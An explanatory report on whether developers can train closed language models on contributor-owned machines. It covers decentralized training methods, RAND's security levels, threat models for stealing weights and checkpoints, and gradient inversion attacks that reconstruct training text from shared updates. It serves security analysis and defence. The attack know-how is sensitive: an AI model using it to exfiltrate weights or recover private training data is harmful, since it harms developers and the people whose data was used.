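# Training closed or sensitive AI models on computers the developer does not control

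## How models are trained on other people's machines

A developer of a large language model normally trains it in a data centre, on thousands of chips housed close together and controlled by one operator. Since about 2020, researchers and start-ups have also trained models on machines scattered across the internet, owned by universities, companies and private individuals. People or organisations that run machines in someone else's training run are called *contributors*. Most of these projects have published the finished model, so it hardly mattered what contributors could copy during training. It matters a great deal for a *closed model*, which its developer intends to keep secret. *Untrusted compute* means machines whose owners the developer cannot rely on to keep secrets or follow instructions. Whether a developer could train a closed model on untrusted compute depends first on how training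 works and what data the machines must exchange.

### What a training run computes

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights* or parameters, which are random before training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the formula and measure how badly it predicted the tokens that came next. This error is the *loss*. They then work backwards through the formula to find how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. The resulting list, one number per weight, is the *gradient*. A rule called an optimiser (usually AdamW, which also takes past gradients into account) turns the gradient into a small correction to the weights, the *update*. A large model needs hundreds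 of thousands of steps. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the count for DeepSeek-v3, a 671-billion-parameter model, at about 235,000.

No single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work among many chips, which must constantly exchange results. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs). *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the links needed for such training, which carry hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in one server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers, with delays of a few millionths of a second. It also stresses that ordinary training is synchronous. Every copy of the model must hold identical weights at every step, so one slow or broken device holds up all the others. Llama 3's run had 419 unexpected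 interruptions in 54 days, even though a single operator controlled the whole cluster.

Home and office connections are thousands of times slower. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-v3 in the ordinary way would take about 5,000 years if contributors had a typical upload speed of 60 Mbit/s. The gradient has one 32-bit number per weight and has to go out and come back at every step, so each of the 235,000 steps would take about eight days.

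### Copies of the whole model that rarely synchronise

Most internet runs get around this by exchanging updates far less often. In *data-parallel* training every site holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own share of the text. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a Google DeepMind paper, let the copies drift apart for hundreds of steps before reconciling them. One round goes like this:

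1. Every site starts from the same weights, θ.
2. Site r trains alone on its own data for H steps, the *inner steps*, using AdamW, and ends with weights θ_r.
3. It subtracts the end from the start: Δ_r = θ − θ_r. This difference sums up what the site learned during the round. It does the job that a gradient does in ordinary training, hence the name *pseudo-gradient*.
4. The sites pool their differences and take the average, Δ.
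5. A second, *outer* optimiser applies Δ to θ, and every site loads the result. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum here, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds.

Without the momentum, the last step is θ − αΔ for some step size α, and with α = 1 the new model is the average of the sites' models. On eight workers, Douillard and colleagues matched fully synchronous training while communicating 500 times less, though efficiency falls as the number of sites grows.

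Contributors can also shrink the update. INTELLECT-1, a run by the start-up Prime Intellect, rounded each number to 8 bits and synchronised every 100 inner steps. Its sites alternated about 38 minutes of computing with about 8 minutes of synchronising. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that shrank the update much further using SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo. From every block of 4,096 values, a site sends only the 64 largest, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This takes 896 bits instead of the usual 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The site records what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's difference, so little is lost permanently. With 20 peers, each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication.

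Those 70 seconds seem too short for the link speeds that Lidin and colleagues report, 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up. Even after compression, one site's update for a 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 GB, which would take well over two minutes to send at 110 Mbit/s. Downloading the other sites' updates would take even longer. The figures would be consistent if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would be eight times faster and more typical of a data centre than of a household.

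In a hypothetical *example run*, a developer trains a closed model of 72 billion parameters, the size of Covenant-72B. The training is data-parallel across eight outside sites, the number in the DiLoCo experiment, and each site has a 1 Gbit/s link. The sites round their updates to 8 bits per weight, as INTELLECT-1's did, so each update is 72 GB and takes 576 seconds, or 9.6 minutes, to send. Each site must also receive the averaged update, which takes extra time unless the link can run at full speed in both directions at once.

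How long the chips sit idle depends on how often the sites synchronise. Covenant-72B's peers, with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs each, needed 40 seconds per inner step. At that pace, synchronising after every step would leave the example run's chips idle 93% of the time. Synchronising every 100 steps would cut the idle time to about 13%, and every 500 steps to under 3%. Bandwidth is therefore manageable for the example run, but each of the eight sites holds all 72 billion weights and receives a fresh copy in every round.

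### Splitting the model into stages

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which takes the output of the one below as its input. In *pipeline-parallel* training, each site holds only some of the layers. The first site runs the text through its layers and sends the intermediate results, called activations, to the second, and so on up to the last site, which computes the loss. The sites then pass gradients back along the same path, and each site uses them to update its own layers.

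Pipeline training is attractive because no participant needs a machine big enough for the whole model. According to Cruz in *Orion-100B*, renting the eight B200s that a Covenant-72B peer needed cost about $50 an hour in mid-2026, while the single older GPU that hosts one stage of his company's pipeline cost $1.25. Cruz has a stake in the comparison, but a data-parallel run can only train a model that fits at its smallest site, while a pipeline can take on a larger model by adding stages.

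Pipelines are difficult because data must cross every boundary between stages for every piece of text. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* gives the example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, where the activations for a single passage of about 4,000 tokens take up 67 MB. At 100 Mbit/s, each hop takes 5 seconds and one forward pass through the model takes nearly 3 minutes. The same pass takes 180 milliseconds on a data-centre network. Pluralis, the company Snewin writes for, redesigned the model to make the activations sent between stages much smaller, which cuts the volume about a hundredfold and the time per hop to 0.05 seconds. Epoch AI points out that the links also matter less for bigger models, because communication grows in proportion to a model's width while computation grows with the square of the width.

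Agora, Pluralis's current system, has *workers* and *trainers*. Each worker has a GPU and holds one of the model's seven stages. Trainers hold no weights and need no GPU; they fetch text, pass activations from one worker to the next and avoid machines that have stopped responding. Several workers hold the same stage, and their weights are averaged every 20 steps. Only Pluralis's own machines do the averaging, since a contributor who dropped out halfway through would spoil the result. During a 40-day run, workers joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run reached 63% of the efficiency of a centralised one on Nvidia's H100 chips. Avraham and colleagues emphasise that no participant ever holds the full model, but Pluralis's own nodes save checkpoints of the stages to cloud storage, so the operator could presumably assemble it, as the developer of a closed model would want to.

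### Sending out only the sample generation

After a model has learned from ordinary text (*pretraining*), developers often continue with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the model is updated to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to Epoch AI, generating the attempts takes more GPU time than computing the gradients from them. The attempts are also much smaller than a gradient because they are text.

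A developer can compute the gradients on its own machines and send the rest of the work to outside machines, which download the current weights, generate attempts and return them. The outside machines can keep working while new weights arrive if they are allowed to use weights that are two to five updates old. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way, using more than 800 outside nodes. It also discarded groups of attempts that all scored the same, because the model can't learn from them. This meant more attempts had to be generated for each update, and the outside network ended up supplying four times as much compute as the training nodes.

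A machine that generates text on its own needs the complete weights, so the weights are about as exposed as in data-parallel training. Prime Intellect later split generation into pipeline stages in its SYNTHETIC-2 data-generation project.

### The runs so far

INTELLECT-1 was the first of the larger runs. The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents* reported that its machines were in the United States, Europe and Asia. The model was weak for its size. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024), it scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, while Meta's smaller LLaMA-2-7B scored 45.3% after training on twice as much text. Nous Research, an open-source AI group, followed with Consilience 40B. Its post *The Next Phase of Psyche* called this the largest distributed pretraining run ever and said the group would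 now move "from provability to performance". Lidin and colleagues measured Consilience at 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% in the same test, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained in a data centre. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, and Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but looks old-fashioned now. Anyone with the hardware could join the training run. About 17 peers contributed to an average round, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run.

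Among newer efforts, Pluralis followed its 7.5-billion-parameter run with Pluralis-8B, the model that Avraham and colleagues report. Orion-100B is the largest model in the group, but Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, stopped training it after two days because of the cost and presents it as a viability test. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a competition rather than a joint run. For 70 days in the summer of 2026, independent participants took the current best model, trained it further however they liked and submitted the result, which replaced the champion if it predicted text measurably better. Of 2,163 challenges, 203 succeeded. The developers report a score of 75.3% on MMLU, which nobody has independently reproduced. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model over four internet-connected nodes, which fell far short of producing a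 finished model.

| Run | Reported | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Compute (operations) | Division of work | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | whole copies | approved; up to 14 nodes at once |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | whole copies | approved |
| INTELLECT-2 | 2025 | 32 billion | – | – | sample generation | over 800 nodes |
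| Pluralis 7.5B | 2025 | 7.5 billion | – | – | pipeline | anyone; over 1,700 consumer GPUs |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | whole copies | anyone; at least 70 peers |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | pipeline | anyone; 330 nodes |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | pipeline | none; 48 rented GPUs |
| Teutonic-I | 2026 | 8.6 billion | – | – | competition | anyone |

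The compute column is an estimate: six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, the rule that reproduces Epoch AI's figure for INTELLECT-1.

Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI and Dendrite Holdings publish their model weights on Hugging Face, a public repository. Pluralis instead wants a model that its contributors own collectively but that none of them can take a copy of, so that the contributors can earn money from it. Of these groups, Pluralis has the problem most like a closed developer's.

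All of these runs are small by the standards of the leading companies. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet pretraining runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about 1,000 times less than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they will hold. To gauge how much compute volunteers might supply, it uses Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on donated computers. At its peak, Folding@home could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. A network with as much hardware as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10²⁷, but nobody has assembled one for AI.

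The 2026 runs give the doubters some support. Covenant-72B, at about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, falls within the range Epoch AI had already set out, and the later runs with a published token count used far fewer. Teutonic-I might be an exception, since its participants trained in private and nobody has added up the operations they used. Epoch AI also expects frontier companies to avoid training over the internet, because they can afford data centres that do it more efficiently. For now, a closed model trained this way would be about the size of the one in the example run.

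### Whose machines they are

"Outside machine" covers three quite different situations. In the first, the developer rents capacity in a commercial data centre. It knows the company and has a contract it can enforce in court, but the company's staff have physical access to the servers. Orion-100B ran on machines rented this way, in five data centres in the United States.

When a known partner, such as a university or another company, operates the machines, the developer knows who is responsible for them and decides whom to admit, but has little say in how the partner manages its site. Only approved participants could join the training of INTELLECT-1 and Consilience 40B. The same was true of an earlier volunteer run in which, according to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), every node's calculations were trusted and every node received a copy of the weights.

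Some models are trained by anonymous volunteers. The Covenant-72B project identified its peers only by registration numbers on a blockchain. Those numbers can change hands, so Lidin and colleagues can give only a minimum for how many people took part. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) lists its compute contributors mostly by online handle, such as @oldmankotaro. If one of these volunteers leaked a secret model, the developer would not know whom to sue.

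Open runs check their contributors, who may attack the run or submit fake work. Macrocosmos's first public launch, in June 2025, collapsed almost immediately from overload and attacks. Snewin mentions the temptation to send back random numbers, which are easier to produce than real gradients. Covenant-72B used a validator that tested whether a peer's update lowered the loss, and whether it helped more on the text assigned to that peer than on other text, which catches people who copy someone else's work. Pluralis checks that each joining machine runs the right software.

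These checks protect the model from bad contributions. Except for the software check, which Snewin himself calls weak, they do nothing to protect secrecy. In the example run, a site that saved all 72 billion weights to a disk would send back the same update as one that did not.

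## Stating what must stay secret, and from whom

Before comparing ways to protect a model on outside machines, a developer has to write down what it wants to protect and from whom. In the example run, it might want to protect the final weights, the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), the training data, the architecture and the training recipe.

### What a thief would gain

The final weights are the most valuable single item. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research institute RAND, concentrates on them because one file holds the results of the developer's spending on chips, data and research. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. To run it, a thief with the weights would need only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computing power, whose cost RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.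 The thief could also use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

The example run's model takes up 144 GB at 16 bits per weight. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will keep only 4 bits of each weight, since models still perform decently that way. The stolen copy would then take up 36 GB, small enough to fit on a memory stick.

Secrecy matters until people can get an equally good model elsewhere. For an ordinary 72-billion-parameter model, that may take only a couple of years, judging by how quickly Covenant-72B's performance came to look dated. A model that could help someone build a weapon needs protection until a public model offers the same help. Nobody can reverse a leak, and RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked.

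Checkpoints are easy to leave off the list because the developer doesn't plan to release them. One from the last days of training is nearly as good as the finished model, and a thief with some chips could complete the training. If the developer adds safety training at the end, an earlier checkpoint will also lack the model's refusals, which would make it more useful to a thief with harmful plans. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of data as one way to get around a security system, and each site in the example run would hold such a copy.

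Training data are harder to keep exclusive. Developers scrape much of their text from public websites or buy it from companies that also sell to others, so stealing it would mainly save a thief the work of collecting and cleaning it. But with patients' records, customers' messages and text licensed on condition of secrecy, the developer is guarding other people's secrets, which may matter for decades after the model is obsolete.

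The architecture is the model's design, including the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect. An engineer can memorize it, and many employees need to know it, so RAND regards it as harder to secure than the weights. Knowing the architecture helps a thief run stolen weights and may suggest improvements to the thief's own models. It loses its value as a secret once the developer publishes it or others adopt something similar.

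The training recipe is everything else the developer knows about how to train a model well, such as how to mix the data and what to do after pretraining. RAND left such knowledge out of its 2024 report, but a second RAND team, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), covered it in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They point out that stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use the method, but could also sell it to someone who has them.

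A recipe stays valuable until someone else discovers the same trick or a better one, which can take weeks or years. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a given performance with language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a secret that halves training compute is worth roughly eight months of the field's progress. They also note that the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so a leak of the weights may expose part of the recipe too.

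A developer can shorten the list. If the example run used a published architecture, public text and a known method such as DiLoCo, only the weights and checkpoints would need protection.

### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND sorts attackers into five *operational capacity* categories, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind an operation. For each category it defines a security level at which a system would probably stop such an operation.

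| Category | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | hobbyist hackers | one person, several days | up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | individual professional hackers | one person, several weeks | up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | ten professionals, several months | up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, one year | up to $10 million | SL4 |
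| OC5 | the most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years | up to $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND puts insiders in the third row with crime syndicates because defending against either takes about the same investment. The grouping is awkward, since a disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than a syndicate but already has access to sensitive systems.

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also meets the requirements of SL1 to SL3. RAND words SL5 more cautiously, saying a developer at that level could "plausibly" claim to stop most OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet reach SL5.

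RAND based the scheme on interviews with about 30 specialists from governments, AI companies and the security industry. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND offers its lists of measures as benchmarks, and those for the higher levels are best read as informed estimates.

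Later work has added to the scheme without replacing it. RAND's June 2024 revision corrected formatting and expanded an appendix. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weights", and added a parallel scale, ISL1 to ISL5, for recipes and other know-how. A developer can choose different levels on the two scales, such as WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also consulted specialists, who rated leaks through people, such as careless conversation, as highly feasible for every category of attacker, including amateurs.

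Work on the top level, SL5, has gone furthest. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns SL5 into 43 specific controls, written as an addition to the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The first version, from March 2026 with an update in June, concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare. The standard's target is 2028 or 2029. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people are working on the plan, including data-centre operators, chip suppliers and decision-makers at AI companies.

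In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make poorly funded attackers increasingly capable. The budgets in the 2024 report, which Nevo led, may therefore overstate what an attack now costs.

### The requirements that affect outside machines

At SL1 and SL2, ordinary commercial data centres are good enough. Someone planning to use outside machines will run into difficulty from SL3 upwards.

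| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | two locked doors or guard posts on every path to the machines; guards who don't work for the building's owner | a separate room; no one enters alone or in a pair without further approval; no phones or laptops nearby | armed guards; nobody works alone; frequent inspections for drill holes and swapped cables |
| Network isolation | weights in a few central places, on machines that no other organisation uses | hardware that caps total output at about 5% of the weights' size per year | a completely isolated network; at most 50 GB leaves per month |
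| Staff vetting | screening every six months for people with access; no outside service can reach the weights | a reliability programme like the one for US nuclear weapons staff; no third parties near the protected machines | protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information |
| Hardware supply | reputable suppliers that the developer has reviewed | source-code audits of all hardware | in-house hardware, or suppliers that highly reliable sources recommend |
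| Weights in use | software that makes copying difficult, even for authorised users | confidential computing that withstands physical attack | weights stay in the isolated network or in purpose-built, tamper-proof modules |

The network row conflicts most directly with training over the internet. At SL4, a protected site could send out only 5% of the model's size per year, which is 1.8 GB for the example run at 4 bits per weight. One 72 GB update would equal 40 years of that limit. Even one update compressed to 2 GB, the size of Covenant-72B's, would exceed the limit for the year. A cap on outgoing traffic would apply equally to real updates and to stolen weights in the same format, even if a developer argued that updates aren't weights.

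RAND's SL5 limit of 50 GB a month, by contrast, is too high for the example run, because the whole 36 GB model would fit within one month's allowance. RAND had models of a terabyte or more in mind, and it warns that output caps may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. The developer would have to lower the SL5 limit in proportion to the model's size. The SL4 cap already scales this way and still applies at SL5.

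*Confidential computing*, in the last row, runs a program inside a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an isolated area of the processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. RAND's specialists overwhelmingly supported it, although in 2024 the GPU versions did not protect against physical attack. RAND's SL4 rule for a finished model lets the program in the TEE decrypt the weights and run the model, but release only its answers. A training site must also release updates. For SL5, RAND leaves open how chips should synchronise weights during training and how to stop an attacker from inferring the weights from the gradients.

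### When the attacker owns the machine

RAND wrote its requirements for AI companies that run their own data centres or rent space in someone else's. It normally treats the operator of a rented data centre as one of the defenders, because the operator's guards keep strangers out and its technicians replace broken parts. A company can meet the physical requirements of SL2 by keeping its weights with a standard cloud provider. RAND trusts the operator less at higher security levels, and doubts that a standard cloud service could meet the storage requirements of SL4.

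The contributor is the person the developer is worried about, and also the one who controls the locks, cameras and access logs around the machine. These may still stop a burglar. Many of the physical attacks on RAND's list, from evading door locks to armed break-ins, are ways of getting near the machine, which its owner can already do. The owner can open the case, attach instruments and try again the next day. The owner also chose the hardware and could have altered it before the run began.

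RAND classes a hobbyist with $1,000 as an OC1 attacker partly because it assumes the hobbyist has no existing access. If the same hobbyist contributes compute, they have an insider's access, and RAND deals with insiders at OC3. SL2 does not cover insiders, so SL3 is the lowest sensible target for untrusted compute.

If the example run accepted anyone with suitable hardware, as Covenant-72B did, an amateur could join near the end, receive the nearly finished weights and leave. At $50 an hour for eight B200 chips, $1,000 would pay for 20 hours.

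Better-funded attackers can also bribe an honest contributor's staff. RAND's specialists gave an OC3 group a 60 to 80% chance of getting at least one step closer to the weights through bribery at an average technology company. The briber can pose as anyone, including someone whose cause the employee supports. RAND also warns that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations. A contributor could be in one of those countries.

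Every additional site adds to the risk of a leak. If, for illustration, each of the eight sites had a 5% chance of leaking the model, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 34%. In a data-parallel run, a single leak is enough to expose the whole model. AI companies are instead restricting where they keep weights. In *Security*, a talk on the SL5 work, the speaker said that some developers still keep weights on researchers' laptops, but expected them to confine the weights increasingly to data centres.

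### Questions for any plan

A developer can ask the same seven questions about any plan to use outside machines. The answers here are for the example run, protected only by a contract.

1. Which assets does each outside machine hold in readable form, and when? Every site holds all the weights throughout the run, along with the architecture, the training program and its share of the data.
2. Who can touch the machine, or give orders to someone who can? The owner and its technicians can, and so can whoever controls the building. The government of the country may be able to compel any of them.
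3. Which attackers must the plan withstand, and for how long? The developer has to choose. For a commercial model the answer might be OC3 attackers for two years.
4. Who would have to collude? Nobody, since one site is enough. If each site held only some of the layers, a thief would need all the stages, and the developer would have to find out whether one person could run several sites under different names.
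5. What does secrecy depend on if the owner is hostile? It depends on the owner's fear of being sued. Other plans rely on the design of a chip or on mathematics, and the developer should know who has tested them.
6. What would a theft look like, and would the developer notice? The site would copy 36 GB to a disk, or send it elsewhere in under five minutes over its 1 Gbit/s link. The developer would notice neither, because the site's updates would stay the same.
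7. What could the developer do afterwards? It could expel the site and sue, if it learned which site was responsible, but it could not get the copy back. Where a thief has taken only encrypted weights, the developer still has to consider whether someone could decrypt them later.

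## What contributors' machines can learn

When a contract is the only protection, the owner of an outside machine can read anything in its memory or on its disks, including the training program. How much readable material the machine holds depends mainly on how the developer divides the work.

### Weights

In the example run, each round of 100 inner steps plus the upload takes about 76 minutes and gives every site a fresh copy of the weights. A site owner who quits and keeps a copy is therefore at most a little over an hour of training behind the developer when they leave.

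A machine that generates attempts for reinforcement learning exposes the weights about as much, and its owner also sees the problems the model is practising on. If the machine scores the attempts too, the owner also has the scoring program. The developer could avoid this by scoring the attempts on its own computers, because they are only text.

In pipeline training, a contributor holds only its own stage. If the example run's model had seven equal stages, as many as Agora's, each would have about 10 billion weights and take up 21 GB. Long (2024) notes in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, an essay on Pluralis's website, that a machine in the middle of the pipeline needs only incoming activations and returning gradients from the other layers. One stage can't produce text alone, but a thief who had most of the stages could freeze them and train replacements for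 the rest. Nobody seems to have measured how much training that would take.

| Machine | Weights | Training text | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel site | all, refreshed every round | its own share, in full | architecture, optimiser, learning rate |
| Sample generator | all, perhaps a few updates old | the problems and its own attempts | architecture |
| First pipeline stage | its own layers | every passage it processes | its own layers' design, optimiser, learning rate |
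| Middle pipeline stage | its own layers | activations only | as for the first stage |
| Last pipeline stage | its own layers | the tokens the model has to predict | as for the first stage |

The last stage computes the loss, so it needs the correct next tokens, which are the training text shifted by one position.

### Confidential text and shared updates

If the example run used as much text as Covenant-72B (1.1 trillion tokens), each of the eight sites would process about 138 billion tokens. At four characters per token, that is roughly 550 GB of readable text that the site's owner could copy. Copying hardly matters for public web pages, but the risk of it rules out giving a site patients' records or licensed text that it has no right to see.

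A developer could keep the confidential text on its own site and give the outside sites only public text. Contributors would not receive the confidential documents, but they would receive updates computed from them. In Covenant-72B, peers downloaded one another's updates, so a contributor in a similar run would receive the developer's individual update. If the sites received only the average, each could still subtract its own update. If there were seven outside sites, they could together subtract all of theirs and recover the developer's update exactly.

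Reconstructing text from an update is called *gradient inversion*. Researchers have mostly studied it for federated learning, where participants such as hospitals or banks keep their data and send updates to a central server, and the server is the attacker. According to *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026), these attacks assume that the attacker can intercept the updates and knows the model's architecture and weights. Any data-parallel site that receives the other sites' updates meets these conditions.

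In early attacks, the attacker started with random input, computed the gradient it would produce, and adjusted the input until that gradient matched the one from the real training data. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) describes how this method, first used on image models, recovered part of the training text of BERT, an early language model. Later attacks added a second language model to steer the search towards plausible sentences. The best recent attacks use algebra to avoid much of the guessing.

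### A small worked case

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its *embedding*. The length of the list is the model's *hidden size*, d. In each attention layer, the part of the model that relates words to one another, the model multiplies these lists by several weight matrices, one of which is the query matrix, W_Q. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, give the gradient for that matrix as

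gradient of W_Q = Zᵀ G

Here each row of Z is the layer's input vector for one token in the batch, and G records how the loss would change if each of the layer's query outputs changed. Every column of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of these input vectors.

Suppose a tiny model has a hidden size of 3 and a vocabulary of four words.

| Word | Embedding |
|---|---|
| patient | (1, 0, 2) |
| fever | (0, 1, 1) |
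| doctor | (1, 2, 1) |
| surgery | (2, 1, 1) |

A site trains on the text "patient fever". Say that G weights "patient" by 1, 2 and 1 in the three columns, and "fever" by 3, −1 and 1. The columns of the gradient are then:

1. 1 × (1, 0, 2) + 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (1, 3, 5)
2. 2 × (1, 0, 2) − 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, −1, 3)
3. 1 × (1, 0, 2) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 3)

The attacker sees only the three results. In each, the third number is twice the first plus the second, so all three columns lie in one plane. The attacker checks every word in the vocabulary against that rule. "Patient" passes, since 2 × 1 + 0 = 2, and so does "fever", since 2 × 0 + 1 = 1. "Doctor" and "surgery" fail because the rule requires third numbers of 4 and 5, but both have 1, so the attacker has found the two words without knowing G.

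This gives the words but not necessarily their order. To find the order, the attacker runs possible sentence openings through the first layer and checks the results against the second layer's gradient. A language model processes each word using only that word and the ones before it, so the attacker can reconstruct the sentence one word at a time. *DAGER* (2024) introduced an attack of this kind.

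The trick works only if the batch has fewer tokens than the hidden size. In the toy model, three unrelated words would make the columns fill all three dimensions, so every word in the vocabulary would pass the test.

### How much text the attacks recover

Real gradients contain rounding errors, so a correct word may narrowly fail a strict test. Kalikman and colleagues therefore search for the embeddings that best fit the gradients of the model's first 15 layers. They also tell the attacker the number of passages and the length of each.

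*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) targets larger batches of longer text. The attack first ranks the tokens in the vocabulary by how well they fit the gradient, looking at each attention head (one of several parallel parts of the layer) separately. It then assembles the likely tokens into candidate sentences, favouring fluent ones. Finally, it computes the gradient each candidate would produce and picks the few whose gradients best add up to the observed one.

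The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures how many tokens the recovered text shares with the original, regardless of order. A score of 100% means the attacker recovered every original token and added no others.

| Attack | Model and text | 1 passage | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalikman and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B, Wikipedia passages of 16 tokens | 98.8% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Li and Li | GPT-J-6B, film reviews of up to 512 tokens | 99.5% | 98.3% | 94.4% | 88.4% |
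| *DAGER*, rerun by Li and Li | GPT-J-6B, the same reviews | 99.2% | 93.2% | 88.5% | 69.3% |

With 16 film reviews in the batch, Li and Li's attack scored 76.4% on a stricter measure that accounts for word order, against 31.6% for *DAGER*. They report that it still recovers meaningful text from batches of 128. Against GPT-2, a much smaller model, the attack took only 11 to 22 minutes to process a batch of 16 reviews on a consumer graphics card, depending on how many candidate sentences it considered.

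Someone who already has a document may find it easier to check whether the developer trained on it than to reconstruct unknown training text. The last step of Li and Li's attack checks whether a given text contributed to a gradient. A publisher, or a rival interested in the developer's sources, could run only that step, although Li and Li did not test this use.

Training text can leak even when the developer sends out only a small part of the weights. In *LoRA* fine-tuning, a developer freezes the original model and trains small added matrices, so the updates are small. *MineGrad* (2026) shows that the gradients of these matrices can still reveal text. For a batch of M passages, the attacker recovers the average of the M embeddings at a given position, then picks the M vocabulary words closest to that average.

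### Long rounds, large batches and compression

The experiments above mostly use a raw gradient from one small batch. An internet training run sends something quite different.

**Local steps.** A DiLoCo site sends the total change from hundreds of steps. Li and Li tested a related case on GPT-2, where the victim trained on a small set of film-review sentences several times before sending its update. Their attack recovered 99.1% of the tokens after two passes and 95.7% after twenty. This shows that local training alone doesn't hide the text, but every pass used the same sentences. A site in the example run would see new text at each step, and none of these studies tested hundreds of such steps. The optimiser probably matters too, because AdamW rescales each number in the gradient separately, which distorts the pattern in the worked case.

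**Batch size.** Kalikman and colleagues say that their signal weakens as the number of tokens approaches the hidden size, and disappears once the gradient fills every dimension. LLaMA-2-70B, which is close in size to the example run's model, has a hidden size of 8,192. If one inner step covered 100 passages of 2,048 tokens, it would contain 204,800 tokens, 25 times the hidden size. A round of 100 steps would contain over 20 million. Li and Li's method is less affected by mixing, but its largest batch of reviews was far smaller than this.

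**Compression.** When Kalikman and colleagues stored the gradients with 16 bits per number instead of 32, recovery fell only from 99.1% to 94.5% for a batch of four. They did not test the 8-bit updates that the example run sends. SparseLoCo removes far more, sending only 64 of every 4,096 values, and Li and Li expect that heavily compressed gradients could make their attack discard the right tokens early. But SparseLoCo adds most of what it leaves out to later updates, so an attacker who collects updates from many rounds may eventually see much of it.

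An update is large enough to contain the text from its training round, although no published attack comes close to extracting it at this scale. The text of a 20-million-token round takes up about 80 MB, and the example run's update takes up 72 GB. Even a 2 GB compressed update is about 25 times larger than the text.

A developer could also add random noise to its updates. Kalikman and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 cut recovery to 71.1% for a single passage and 19.4% for a batch of eight. Adding noise while fine-tuning the same model barely reduced its accuracy on a question-answering test until the noise was ten times stronger. This suggests that a developer could add enough noise to defeat the attack without losing much accuracy, at least when fine-tuning. They did not train a model from scratch with noise.

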